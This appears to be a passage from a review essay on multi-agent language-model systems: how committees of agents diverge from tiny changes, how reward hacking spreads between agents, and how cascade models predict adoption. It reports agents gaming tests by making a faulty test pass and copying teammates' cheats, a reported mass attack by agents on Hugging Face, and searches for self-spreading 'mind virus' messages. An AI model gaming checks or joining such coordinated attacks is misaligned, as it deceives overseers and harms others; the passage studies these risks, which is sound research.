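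They then replayed it, but at a chosen token they shifted the model's internal state once, by between 0.1% and 100% of its size, and let the model carry on as usual. A trial counted as a branch if any of the next ten tokens differed from the original. Where the top two tokens had been nearly tied, 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%) branched. Where the model had clearly preferred one token, none of 2,560 did. Even without the two largest shift sizes, 142 of 3,840 trials branched at near-ties and none of 1,920 did at clear preferences.

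The direction of the shift also mattered. Shifts that narrowed the gap between the top two tokens caused a branch in 43% of trials, compared with 2.5% for shifts that widened it. This is strong evidence that a replayed discussion can fork at near-ties, at least in this model. The exact rates are less reliable because all these trials came from only five of the agents' turns. The contrast also held for words rather than punctuation, for five other policy questions and for a smaller Qwen model.

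Shimao and Khern-am-nuai continued 15 of the branches from near-tied tokens to the end of the discussion. The text stayed different in all 15, but the agents' preferences or decision changed in only four. Three of those four ended with a different final decision.

The researchers chose which branches to continue, so four out of 15 is not an estimate of how often a changed word changes a decision. Their disturbances were also artificial, and they did not measure how large natural rounding errors are at the same point in the model. They did show that a change in one token can lead, step by step, to a change in a committee's vote. They did not run the same test on an agent talking to itself, so they could not say whether the committee made the difference larger than a single agent would have.

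### Committees that read slightly different text

An earlier experiment tested more natural changes on more questions. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) wrote 12 policy scenarios with three options each, two scenarios each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. Committees of five agents discussed a scenario for 20 rounds. In every round, each agent received the scenario, a table of the members' current preferences and recent arguments.

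In the first part of the study, the committees ran on the same Qwen model in a fully deterministic set-up. The researchers gave them 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten light rephrasings written by an AI, and nine that differed only in formatting. The researchers checked by hand that every version kept the same numbers, options and constraints. Exact reruns were identical, so any difference between runs had to come from the wording or layout.

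To measure how far apart the runs were, they averaged the five agents' preferences in each round. Suppose that one committee's average is 50%, 30% and 20% for the three options, and another's is 40%, 40% and 20%. The ordinary straight-line distance between those two points is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. With *R* runs, the average distance in round *t* is

*D*(*t*) = (sum of the distances between all pairs of runs in round *t*) / (number of pairs)

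where the number of pairs is *R*(*R* − 1)/2, or 190 for 20 runs. The researchers plotted the logarithm of *D*(*t*) for rounds 3 to 20 and fitted a straight line. If distances grow exponentially, the slope of this line estimates the Lyapunov exponent λ.

The slopes were positive in nearly all 12 scenarios, whether or not the agents had assigned roles, so the committees generally moved apart as they talked. Harmless changes of wording also often altered the final recommendation, most often in four scenarios, one each on health, income, speech and climate. In the health scenario, changes in formatting alone separated the runs.

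This result is worrying for anyone who wants to rely on such a committee. Someone reading one transcript would see a sensible discussion ending in a recommendation, with no sign that an extra line break might have led to a different one.

It is weaker evidence that discussion amplifies small differences. Shimao and colleagues describe the changed wording as a change in the starting point, but the agents received the scenario again in every round. A phrase that made one option sound slightly better could have moved the committee a little further toward that option each time, without any amplification.

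When the agents gave a single independent judgement without discussion, the recommendation often, but not always, depended less on the wording. The drop was clearest in three of the most sensitive scenarios. This supports the idea that discussion increased the effect of wording, but the agents also lost 19 further rounds in which to write and reconsider. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of reading one another's arguments from the effect of having more rounds.

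### How fast the committees moved apart

In the second part of the study, Shimao and colleagues ran the same committee of commercial models on the same scenario about 20 times at a temperature of 0. They changed nothing between runs, so the runs differed only through variation on the companies' servers. For the health scenario, they reported four slopes. Dividing ln 2 by each slope gives the number of rounds the distance takes to double, and *e*^(17 × slope) gives the growth factor over the 17 rounds from round 3 to round 20.

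| Committee | Slope | Doubling time | Growth over 17 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 rounds | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 13 rounds | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 rounds | 5 times |
| Mixed models, with roles | 0.0519 | 13 rounds | 2.4 times |

This growth is modest. During the experiment, the distance did not double in the slowest committee and doubled a little more than twice in the fastest. By comparison, an error that doubled every round would grow about 130,000-fold in 17 rounds.

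Growth this slow can occur without amplification. Suppose chance moves each committee's preferences by a small independent step in every round, and nothing magnifies the steps. The typical distance between two committees that started together then grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Fitting a line to the logarithm of that distance over rounds 3 to 20 gives a slope of about 0.051, very close to the slopes for the two committees with roles. If the committees moved apart at a constant speed, the slope would be about 0.102, which is higher than any in the table.

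A positive slope is therefore not enough to show exponential growth. Exponential growth makes the curve of *D*(*t*) bend upwards on an ordinary plot until *D* nears its limit, but the bend is too slight to see if the distance grows to only 1.5 times its starting value. Halfway through, an exponential curve would have reached 1.22 times the starting distance and a straight line 1.25. If the distance grows to 5 times its starting value, the halfway figures are 2.2 and 3, which are easier to tell apart, but noise in 20 runs could still blur the difference.

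A better test would vary the size of the initial difference. Making it ten times smaller would only delay the separation in a chaotic system, but if differences only add up, the later difference would also be ten times smaller. Researchers would have to run this test on the deterministic committees, because fresh server noise in every round would hide the effect.

The distance between two committees, *D*(*t*), can be at most √2, or about 1.41, when each is unanimous for a different option. Chaotic systems have such limits too, so this one does not count against chaos. But a low limit makes chaos hard to detect, because a difference can grow only from its initial size up to that limit.

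Shimao and colleagues offer the slope as a practical index of instability, not as proof of chaos in the mathematical sense. It works well for comparing committees. Their practical conclusion does not depend on chaos, because committees with identical instructions diverged, whatever the cause, even at temperature 0.

### Roles, mixed models and memory

The slopes depended heavily on how the committee was set up. Giving the agents roles, such as defending individual rights or the welfare of the population, raised the slope in the health scenario from 0.0221 to 0.0541. Mixing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, without roles, raised it to 0.0947. Committees with both roles and mixed models had a slope of 0.0519, about the same as with roles alone, so adding variety does not always increase instability. Across all 12 scenarios, committees that used one model and no roles usually had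 the lowest slope.

In the health scenario, removing the instructions for the chair, who had to pull the discussion together, lowered the slope more than removing any other role's instructions. The effect was in the same direction in all five scenarios tested, but was clear in only two. A chair's synthesis may give one version of events extra weight in everything that follows. If so, a small error in the synthesis would matter more than one in a single member's argument.

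The memory experiment is the most informative about mechanism, as old differences seem to persist because agents keep rereading old arguments. The agents normally saw the 15 most recent arguments. When the researchers cut this to three, the slope fell in all four scenarios they tried. They cut it to one in two scenarios, and the slope fell below its usual level in both. This agrees with Jaca and colleagues' finding that a single model's runs stayed together when the model could no longer see the disturbed text.

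Shorter memory would have this effect whether the agents amplify differences or merely accumulate them, so the result does not show which they do. It also has a likely drawback that Shimao and colleagues did not measure. An agent that sees only one earlier argument can't build on anything from five rounds ago, whether it was an accident or a good idea.

### Interaction compared with a fixed opponent

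A direct test of whether interaction amplifies small differences needs the same small change in two settings, one where the agent interacts with others like itself and one where it doesn't. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) came closest to this in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, a follow-up to their work on robustness audits.

Their agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each agent's prompt described it as a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this description as a plain paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

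When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain paragraph and 23.0% with the bulleted list. The list also changed the wording, turning "while staying competitive" into a separate instruction to "stay strategic and competitive", though most people would still call the two descriptions equivalent.

To see how much of this came from interaction, Ye and colleagues had each agent play four simple programs instead. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and one copied the agent's last move. They averaged the size of the effect over the four programs. The table gives the change in cooperation, in percentage points, for two rewordings of the plain paragraph.

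| Model | List, against programs | List, against a copy | Table, against programs | Table, against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Interaction amplified the effect of the bulleted list in three of the four model families and reduced it in DeepSeek. The table changed GPT-5.2's cooperation against the programs by 58.9 points, more than the list did, but two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated almost equally often whether they were given the paragraph or the table. Interaction can therefore amplify the effect of one harmless rewording and reduce the effect of another, even for the same model in the same game.

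Ye and colleagues made the same comparison for other changes, such as describing the game in moral terms or presenting its history as a story. Twelve pairs of wordings and four models gave 48 comparisons. Interaction amplified the effect in nine, reduced it in 15 and made no detectable difference in 24. These totals are only a rough guide, because the comparisons overlap and Ye and colleagues did not correct these results for the number of tests. The totals still don't fit well with a general rule that interaction makes small differences grow.

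The fixed opponents are an imperfect baseline. Three of the four programs ignored what the agent did, so the agent could not start feedback in which one defection provokes another. When two copies played each other, both had the new description, so two players had changed instead of one. Giving the new description to only one of the two agents would separate the effect of interaction from the effect of changing both players.

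Their second simulation, the social network from their earlier audit, shows how a small change can affect a group without altering what each agent appears to do. When the researchers rewrote the agents' profiles from bullet points into prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action, such as posting or replying, 99.7% of the time, but the same person to interact with only 55.1% of the time. Agents with the same opinions also clustered together less. The rewriting had no clear effect on clustering for the Claude and DeepSeek models.

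*ValueFlow* (2026) also found mixed results. It arranged agents in layers of five, altered the values of only the first layer, and measured how much of the change reached later layers. The change persisted for values on which a single agent was easily swayed, but faded within the first few layers for values on which it was hard to sway. This fits the physicists' view, because a measurement on one agent indicated how the whole chain would behave.

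In *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026), language models control vehicles in traffic, and small differences between their decisions grow into large disturbances. The growth is partly physical, because one vehicle's braking forces the next to brake. The paper lists three conditions for the same effect in other systems, such as warehouse robots and swarms of drones. The models' output must drive continuous motion, the motion must include a safety response such as braking, and the system must amplify disturbances faster than it damps them. The last condition nearly assumes the conclusion, so engineers can use it to decide what to measure but not to predict the result. The effect may also depend on vehicles following one another in a single line.

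### What would settle the question

The most useful missing experiment is a matched control. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai propose comparing agents that share a transcript, agents that don't, and a single agent. For a fair comparison, each setup would need to write the same amount of text on the same question, with the same small change made once at the same point. If the single agent's runs diverged as fast as the committee's, the instability would come from language models in general. If the committee's runs diverged faster, interaction would be amplifying the difference. They might also diverge more slowly, because several agents can outvote or correct one that has made a mistake.

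Researchers also need to repeat these tests on stronger models. Both deterministic committee studies used Qwen models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, the commercial committees mostly ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and even GPT-5.2 is no longer among the most capable models. It isn't obvious whether stronger models would diverge more or less. They may have fewer near-ties on questions they understand well, and may be better at noticing another agent's mistake. But agents now work for much longer, and a model that flipped only one token in 10,000 would still flip about ten in a 100,000-token task.

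The choice of task may matter most. A policy question with three defensible options is a kind of near-tie, and the agents can't learn from the discussion that they have gone wrong. In software projects, a failing test can bring two diverging projects back towards the same working program, but early design decisions can also drive them further apart. A company could test which effect is stronger by running twenty copies of a real project, changing one word of the first message in ten of them, and comparing the two groups' designs and test results.

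## Does one agent's behaviour spread through a network?

Agents often copy one another, but a behaviour keeps spreading only if the agents that adopt it each pass it on to more than one other agent on average. In experiments from 2026, some models copied a teammate's cheating almost every time and others never did. Which models copied, and how far the cheating went, depended heavily on the task and the setting.

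### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, *R*, for the average number of people each infected person infects. For a behaviour, *R* is the average number of agents that copy each adopter. If *n* agents see each adopter act, and each copies with probability *p*, then

*R* = *n* × *p*

With six observers, *R* exceeds 1 when *p* is above one sixth, or about 17%.

If *R* is 0.8, the first adopter leads to 0.8 new adopters on average, those lead to 0.64, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − *R*), or five adopters including the first. If *R* is 1.5, the average number of new adopters grows to 7.6 at the fifth step and 58 at the tenth. This growth continues until agents that haven't seen the behaviour start to run out.

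These are averages, and chance matters a great deal at the start. With six observers and a *p* of 25%, *R* is 1.5, but there is an 18% chance that nobody copies the first adopter. About a third of such chains eventually die out. One trial in which a behaviour dies out is therefore weak evidence that *R* is below 1.

Adopters may also stop showing the behaviour. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model from epidemiology in which *n* is the number of agents an adopter reaches before it recovers or somebody isolates it. An agent that shows a behaviour to two others an hour, and stops after three hours on average, reaches an average of six. Correcting adopters twice as fast would halve *R* without changing how readily other agents copy them.

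### Overlapping neighbourhoods and repeated exposure

The formula assumes that each adopter reaches agents that haven't seen the behaviour before. Suppose that agents sit on a triangular grid with six neighbours each, and agent B copies its neighbour A. Two of B's other five neighbours are also neighbours of A, so B shows the behaviour to only three new agents. If every agent had a single chance to copy, *p* would have to exceed 33% for the behaviour to keep spreading. If the same number of links were placed at random, B would usually reach five new agents, and *p* would have to exceed only 20%.

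But agents usually get more than one chance. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, assume that each adopting neighbour has an independent probability β of persuading an agent in each round. With *m* such neighbours, the agent adopts with probability

1 − (1 − β)^*m*

If β is 10%, one neighbour has a 10% chance of persuading the agent, and six together have a 47% chance. Overlap therefore slows a behaviour's spread to new parts of a network but makes it more likely to take hold where it is already present. The effect is stronger if agents, like Granovetter's rioters, have thresholds and won't act until several others have.

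### Cheating alone and in teams

The most detailed evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid preregistered each experiment's design, sample size and predictions. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents submitted correct code that failed the faulty test or reported the fault, while cheating agents made the faulty test pass.

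In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of teammates' earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy. The cause was one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record and without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

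Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the teams produced these cheats themselves, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead its teammates to cheat too. A later experiment avoided this by planting a set number of accepted cheats in the record.

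| Model | No cheat in the record | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

*R* includes only the increase over the first column, since the other cheaters would have cheated anyway. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate by 41 to 77 percentage points. If six agents saw each cheat, *R* would be about 2.5 to 4.6, well above 1 for all three models.

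Further cheats added less than the formula for independent exposures predicts. For gpt-5.6-terra, the effect of one cheat implies a cheating rate of 89% after three, but the actual rate was 68%. Some agents seem not to cheat on certain problems, however many examples they see.

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model that Vaid tested, never copied a cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so cheating could not have spread through a team of instances of this model under these conditions.

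### Accepted and rejected cheats

Vaid expected agents to copy a cheat because they would take its acceptance as a sign that cheating was allowed. The label did affect copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But most agents still copied the cheat, and most also copied one labelled "rejected" from the start.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and decided what to accept. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. Some might have done so anyway. A rejected cheat still shows an agent how to pass a test that its own correct programs keep failing, which seems to be a second reason for copying, alongside permission.

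A method with no sign of approval had a smaller effect on agents working alone. Showing them a working cheat from an unnamed source raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. It is hard to say how much each reason contributes, because the effect of removing a label depended on what else the agents could see. When they saw the acceptance sentence, 81 of 84 agents copied a labelled cheat and 74 of 84 copied an unlabelled one. With neither the sentence nor the label, about 54 of 84 copied the cheat.

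The habit also partly carried over to new tasks. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat then received a second problem with an empty record, in the same conversation, and 70% cheated on it, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The habit seems to have depended mostly on the earlier conversation staying in the agent's context, so starting a new session would have removed most of it.

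### Warnings from honest agents

A warning in the team's chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule greatly reduced cheating if it came early enough. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. If six agents saw each cheat, *R* would be at most about 4.6 with no warning, 0.9 with one and 0.15 with two, so one warning would be only just enough to stop the spread.

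The same kind of warning was much less effective after a cheat had been accepted. In a direct comparison, 82% of warned agents cheated when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when there was no label. In another test with an accepted cheat, a note that an honest agent left in the record above its own code made almost no difference.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem over several rounds and saw six neighbours' previous code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents always submitted correct code. The honest agents posted warnings in some networks and stayed silent in others.

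On the first of two problems, 11% of agents in the silent networks cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. The share grew by a factor of about 1.4 each round. In the networks with warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. Across the experiment, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

The planted cheater can't have caused most of the early cheating. Of the 191 other agents in each network, 11%, or about 21, had cheated, but only six could have seen the planted cheater's code by then. Another of Vaid's experiments suggests why the rest cheated. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Seeing honest work fail can apparently start new cheating, which then spreads alongside the planted cheater's.

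The growth of 1.4 times per round is not *R* either, because an agent that cheated in two successive rounds counted in both. If every cheater continued, each one would have added only 0.4 new cheaters per round on average, and *R* would depend on how many rounds it went on cheating.

The comparison between neighbours has a similar weakness to the one between teams, because Vaid did not randomly assign which agents had cheating neighbours. This makes the evidence for copying weaker in the networks than in the teams, where Vaid controlled what each agent saw. But copying was so strong in the controlled experiments with the same model that it would be surprising if it had played no part in the networks.

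None of the 3,055 agents working on the second problem, about a third of all agents in the network experiment, cheated. The same model in the same kind of network can therefore have an *R* well above zero on one problem and no spread on another. All the problems were programming tasks with a faulty test that honest work could not pass, which is unusual. These results are therefore weak evidence of how often cheating would spread among agents whose honest work usually passes.

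### When honest work dilutes cheating

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that agents could solve honestly. They trained small models to cheat, then gave the small models' programs to other models as examples. After seeing ten programs from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

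This is almost the reverse of Vaid's ranking, in which OpenAI's models copied and Anthropic's did not, though the two studies used different versions. Even within one study, GPT-5.5, which otherwise had a low rate, cheated in about 25% of cases when it had failed at its first attempt and could try again with the error report. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that resists copying in one setting will resist it in another.

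Hu and colleagues also worked out when the share of cheats grows as agents learn from one another's successful programs. Suppose that a small share *x* of the programs in circulation are cheats, and each agent sees *k* of them. The chance that it sees one cheat is about *kx*. If it then cheats successfully with probability θ, and otherwise succeeds honestly with probability *u*, the share of cheats among the next set of successful programs is about *kxθ*/*u*. The share therefore changes at each step by a factor of

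*R* = *kθ*/*u*

For example, if *k* is 5, θ is 10% and agents solve 80% of tasks honestly, *R* is about 0.6 and cheating dies out. If they solve only 30% honestly, *R* is about 1.7 and cheating grows, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat.

Their experiments followed this pattern. Over the full set of tasks, honest programs generally diluted the cheats as work passed from agent to agent. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the original source was gone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimated *R* exceeded 1 when the programs contained comments justifying the cheat, and these comments became more common and more persuasive along the chain. Better models may therefore spread less cheating simply because they succeed honestly more often, at least until people give them harder tasks.

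### The shape of the network

Cheating in Vaid's networks reached 34% of agents when links were random and 26% when linked agents had neighbours in common. Shared neighbours should limit the spread, which fits these figures, but the experiment was too small to establish the effect.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) got a much cleaner result by controlling how agents copied each other. Six instances of grok-4.3 each had a private source of information with a stated reliability, and one began with a false claim. The others accepted the claim only when their own source was less reliable than the neighbour's report. One third of the exposed agents accepted it, regardless of the network. Agents therefore passed the claim to an average of 0.67 others when they had two neighbours, 1.33 when they had four and 1.67 when they had five.

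This mostly confirms that the agents followed the rule, since *R* is the number of neighbours times one third. The complete runs are more informative. Going from two neighbours to four raised the share of other agents that ever accepted the claim from 20% to 33%, but a fifth neighbour had no further effect. It raised *R* without reaching any new susceptible agents. In Niu and colleagues' mathematical model, extra links leave *R* unchanged if each agent divides a fixed number of messages among its neighbours.

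Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in teams with four different layouts and fitted their formula to the results.

| Layout | Chance of adoption per link, per round | Final share of agents adopting |
|---|---|---|
| One central agent | 67% | 100% |
| Layers | 92% | 92% |
| Layers with sideways links | 85% | 82% |
| Decentralised mesh | 37% | 98% |

The mesh had by far the lowest chance of copying per link (β), but nearly every agent in it ended up adopting the claim because agents heard it from several neighbours. With a β of 37%, four adopting neighbours would persuade an agent 84% of the time in a single round. Ranking the layouts by β alone would have made the mesh look safest.

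More links can also reduce errors. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), agents in a chain accumulated about twice as much error as agents in a star or mesh. Each agent made small random mistakes, and averaging the work of four agents halved the typical error. But averaging can't remove a mistake that the agents have copied from one another.

An agent's position in the network also doesn't reliably predict how far a change in its behaviour will spread. In *ValueFlow*, a formula based on how many agents the changed agent could reach and how many it listened to explained only about 12% of the variation in spread. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) found a clear link between the network's layout and one measure of how well information travelled, but less consistent links with its other measures.

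### Cases of little or no spread

Errors given to a single agent often fade. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted factual errors into teams of Qwen agents that answered questions by combining facts from several documents. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that used the shared input received the error, but by an average of about 2 to 4 points when only one agent did.

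That gap matters for interpreting failures in real systems. If twenty agents make the same mistake, one may have passed it to the rest, or all twenty may have read the same bad document. The final pattern may look the same in both cases, although *R* could be zero in the second.

Researchers have also deliberately designed messages to spread. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to find messages that agents would adopt and pass on. Some spread through teams of six coding agents, but when the first agent could contact only one other, most attempts got no further than that second agent. When pairs of agents met briefly in series, they passed on the selected messages about half the time after the first meeting. At that rate, each carrier would need to meet more than two others for a message to reach a growing number of agents.

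But the same search found no message that could spread by persuasion alone on a simulated social network. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the effect. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found several attempts on the real Moltbook, but none was very successful. A short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune, and harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones.

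Some ideas also changed as they spread. A message about American dominance turned into one about the agents' dependence on their computer system. Agents kept passing it on, but it had lost most of its original ideology. Anyone measuring *R* therefore has to specify how much a behaviour can change and still count as the same one.

### Measuring *R* in deployed systems

Records from real systems provide some of the data needed for this calculation. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports that the average agent on Moltbook had 4.16 connections. If only those agents saw its behaviour, *p* would have to exceed 24% for *R* to pass 1. But agents on Moltbook also read a shared feed, and the number of connections doesn't show how often agents copy each other. *MoltGraph* (2026) found that comments by three prominent agents in one community drew follow-up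 comments from others 97% of the time. This doesn't measure copying either, because a reply may disagree with the original comment.

According to Greenblatt (2026), behaviour spread among OpenAI agents through a shared message board in July 2026, and about 700 of the board's roughly 1,200 users joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The number of participants is not enough to calculate *R*, because some may have acted on similar instructions or reached the same idea independently.

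Wu and colleagues say that *R* has to be estimated in systems that record contacts, copying and recovery, not from a test of one agent's response. The most convincing method would be to vary at random what agents see. For example, an operator could hide an adopter's work from a random half of the agents that would normally read it, then compare how often each half adopts the behaviour. The difference would give *p* without counting agents that would have acted anyway. Multiplying *p* by the number of agents that see each adopter's work for the first time would give a first estimate of *R*, which operators could check by following later adopters. They could begin with a harmless behaviour, such as a style of naming files, and repeat the measurement for each model and type of task.

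## Can measurements of single agents predict a cascade?

Measurements of one agent can predict how far a post will spread among a thousand similar agents, and roughly how many initial sharers it needs, if the prediction accounts for how many contacts each agent has. The evidence comes from agents that have no memory and answer only yes or no. The method may not work for agents that keep notes and choose their own contacts, and even for simple agents it is least reliable near a tipping point.

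### Why easily persuaded agents matter

The reproduction number indicates whether a behaviour will take off, but not how many agents will eventually adopt it. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) addresses both questions by placing people like Granovetter's rioters on a network. Each person adopts a behaviour once a certain fraction of their contacts has.

If everyone's threshold is 18%, a person with five contacts adopts as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%. A person with six contacts waits for a second, because one in six is about 17%. Watts called people "vulnerable" if one contact's adoption is enough to make them adopt, and "stable" otherwise. *Local cascades induced global contagion*, a study of how people adopt online services, uses the same categories alongside "innovators", who adopt without prompting.

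One adopter can set off a cascade across a very large network only if the vulnerable people form a connected cluster that runs through the whole network. Once the people in that cluster have adopted, many stable people have several adopting contacts and adopt too. Such a cluster doesn't form if people have too few contacts, because the vulnerable groups are cut off from one another, or too many, because hardly anyone is vulnerable. With a threshold of 18%, large cascades occurred when people had between about one and six contacts on average.

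In one set of simulations of networks near the upper limit, 999 of 1,000 initial shocks died out quickly and the other spread through the whole network. Nothing about that shock would have distinguished it in advance, and someone who had watched a few hundred shocks die out would probably have thought the network safe.

### A thousand agents and four posts

Watts, like Granovetter, had to assume people's thresholds. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) instead measured the agents' responses and tested whether a cascade calculation could predict what a population would do.

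The simulated social network had 1,000 agents, all running on the small open model mistral:7b. Each agent's prompt described it as a social media user trying to maximise engagement, and included a post and the number of accounts the agent followed that supported the post. The agent then answered yes or no to resharing it. Two of the four posts called for limiting or stopping migration, one for defunding the police, and one for everybody to have the right to own a gun.

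Each run began with a randomly chosen fraction of the agents, called seeds, already sharing the post. In every round, if any of an agent's contacts had started sharing since its last decision, the program asked the agent whether to share the post. An agent that declined could reconsider when another contact shared, but sharing was permanent. The run ended when a round produced no new sharers.

Baumann and Starnini used two kinds of random network, a sparse one in which agents averaged two contacts and a denser one in which they averaged five. In a third kind, agents averaged about six contacts, but most had three to five and a few hubs had far more, up to 155.

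The response *f*(*m*, *k*) is the probability that an agent shares when asked once, after *m* of its *k* contacts have shared. To measure it, they gave single agents the same prompt with different values of *m* and *k*. They asked 200 times for each combination, which took about two million queries per post.

Whether an agent shared a post depended on both the number of its contacts who had shared it and its total number of contacts. The fraction alone was not enough to predict the agent's answer. When 20% of contacts had shared, agents with 10 contacts shared at most 1% of the time, while agents with 100 contacts shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The number of sharers alone was not enough either. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share when about 6 or 7 contacts had shared, while agents with 152 contacts needed about 12 to 18, a larger number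 but a smaller fraction.

Which post it was affected sharing most when agents had few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82% of the time if it was the gun post and at most 23% of the time if it was any of the others.

### From single answers to a final size

An agent may see a post several times before it gives in, so the calculation needs the chance that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so. That is one minus the chance that it declined every time:

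*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)]

Suppose an agent's chances of sharing at three successive exposures are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. It declines all three times with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so it has shared by the third exposure with probability 0.64. A test of the third exposure alone would give 0.5.

The same agent could be described as having a fixed but hidden threshold. The threshold is one sharer with probability 0.1, two with probability 0.18 and three with probability 0.36. With the remaining probability of 0.36, the agent never shares. Described this way, the agents are a version of Granovetter's crowd.

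The next step is to work out how many sharing contacts agents will have. Let *q* be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared. That agent was either a seed or persuaded by its other contacts. Each of those contacts is also at the end of a link, so each has shared with probability *q* too. The calculation therefore looks for a value of *q* that reproduces itself:

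*q* = ρ + (1 − ρ) × Σ *w*(*k*) × *A*(*k*, *q*)

Here ρ is the share of agents that are seeds, and Σ sums over every number of contacts *k*. The weight *w*(*k*) is the probability that a link leads to an agent with *k* contacts. Well-connected agents count for more because they are at the end of more links. *A*(*k*, *q*) is the probability that such an agent is persuaded by its other *k* − 1 contacts. It equals *F*(*m*, *k*) times the probability that exactly *m* of those contacts have shared, summed over every *m*. Leaving out the contact at the near end of the link ensures that two agents can't each count as having persuaded the other.

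For example, let every agent have three contacts and the chances of sharing given above, with 10% of agents as seeds. *F* is 0.1 after one exposure and 0.28 after two, so the equation becomes

*q* = 0.1 + 0.9 × [0.1 × 2*q*(1 − *q*) + 0.28 × *q*²]

Starting from *q* = 0, repeated substitution gives 0.1, then 0.119, and soon settles at about 0.123. A final calculation with all three contacts gives about 14% of agents sharing in the end, so the seeds have persuaded only another 4% of the population.

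For some responses, the equation has several solutions. The cascade grows from the seeds, so it stops at the smallest solution. Adding a few more seeds can make that solution disappear, and *q* then climbs to a much higher one, which produces a sudden, large cascade.

James Gleeson and Diarmuid Cahalane published this method in 2007. According to *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* (2020), it is valid when agents have two states and never switch back, and when more active neighbours never make an agent less likely to be active. The measured response *f* sometimes fell as more contacts shared, but *F* meets this last condition because every exposure is another chance to share. The method also assumes that few of an agent's contacts are connected to each other, which was nearly true of these artificial networks but is often false of groups of friends.

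### How well the predictions did

Baumann and Starnini compared the calculation with full populations, in which a language model made every decision. They ran 100 cascades for each combination of post, network and number of seeds. The table gives the predicted share of seeds at which a cascade reaches half the agents.

| Post | Sparse random network | Denser random network | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
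| Limit migration | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Stop migration | not reached by 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Defund the police | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

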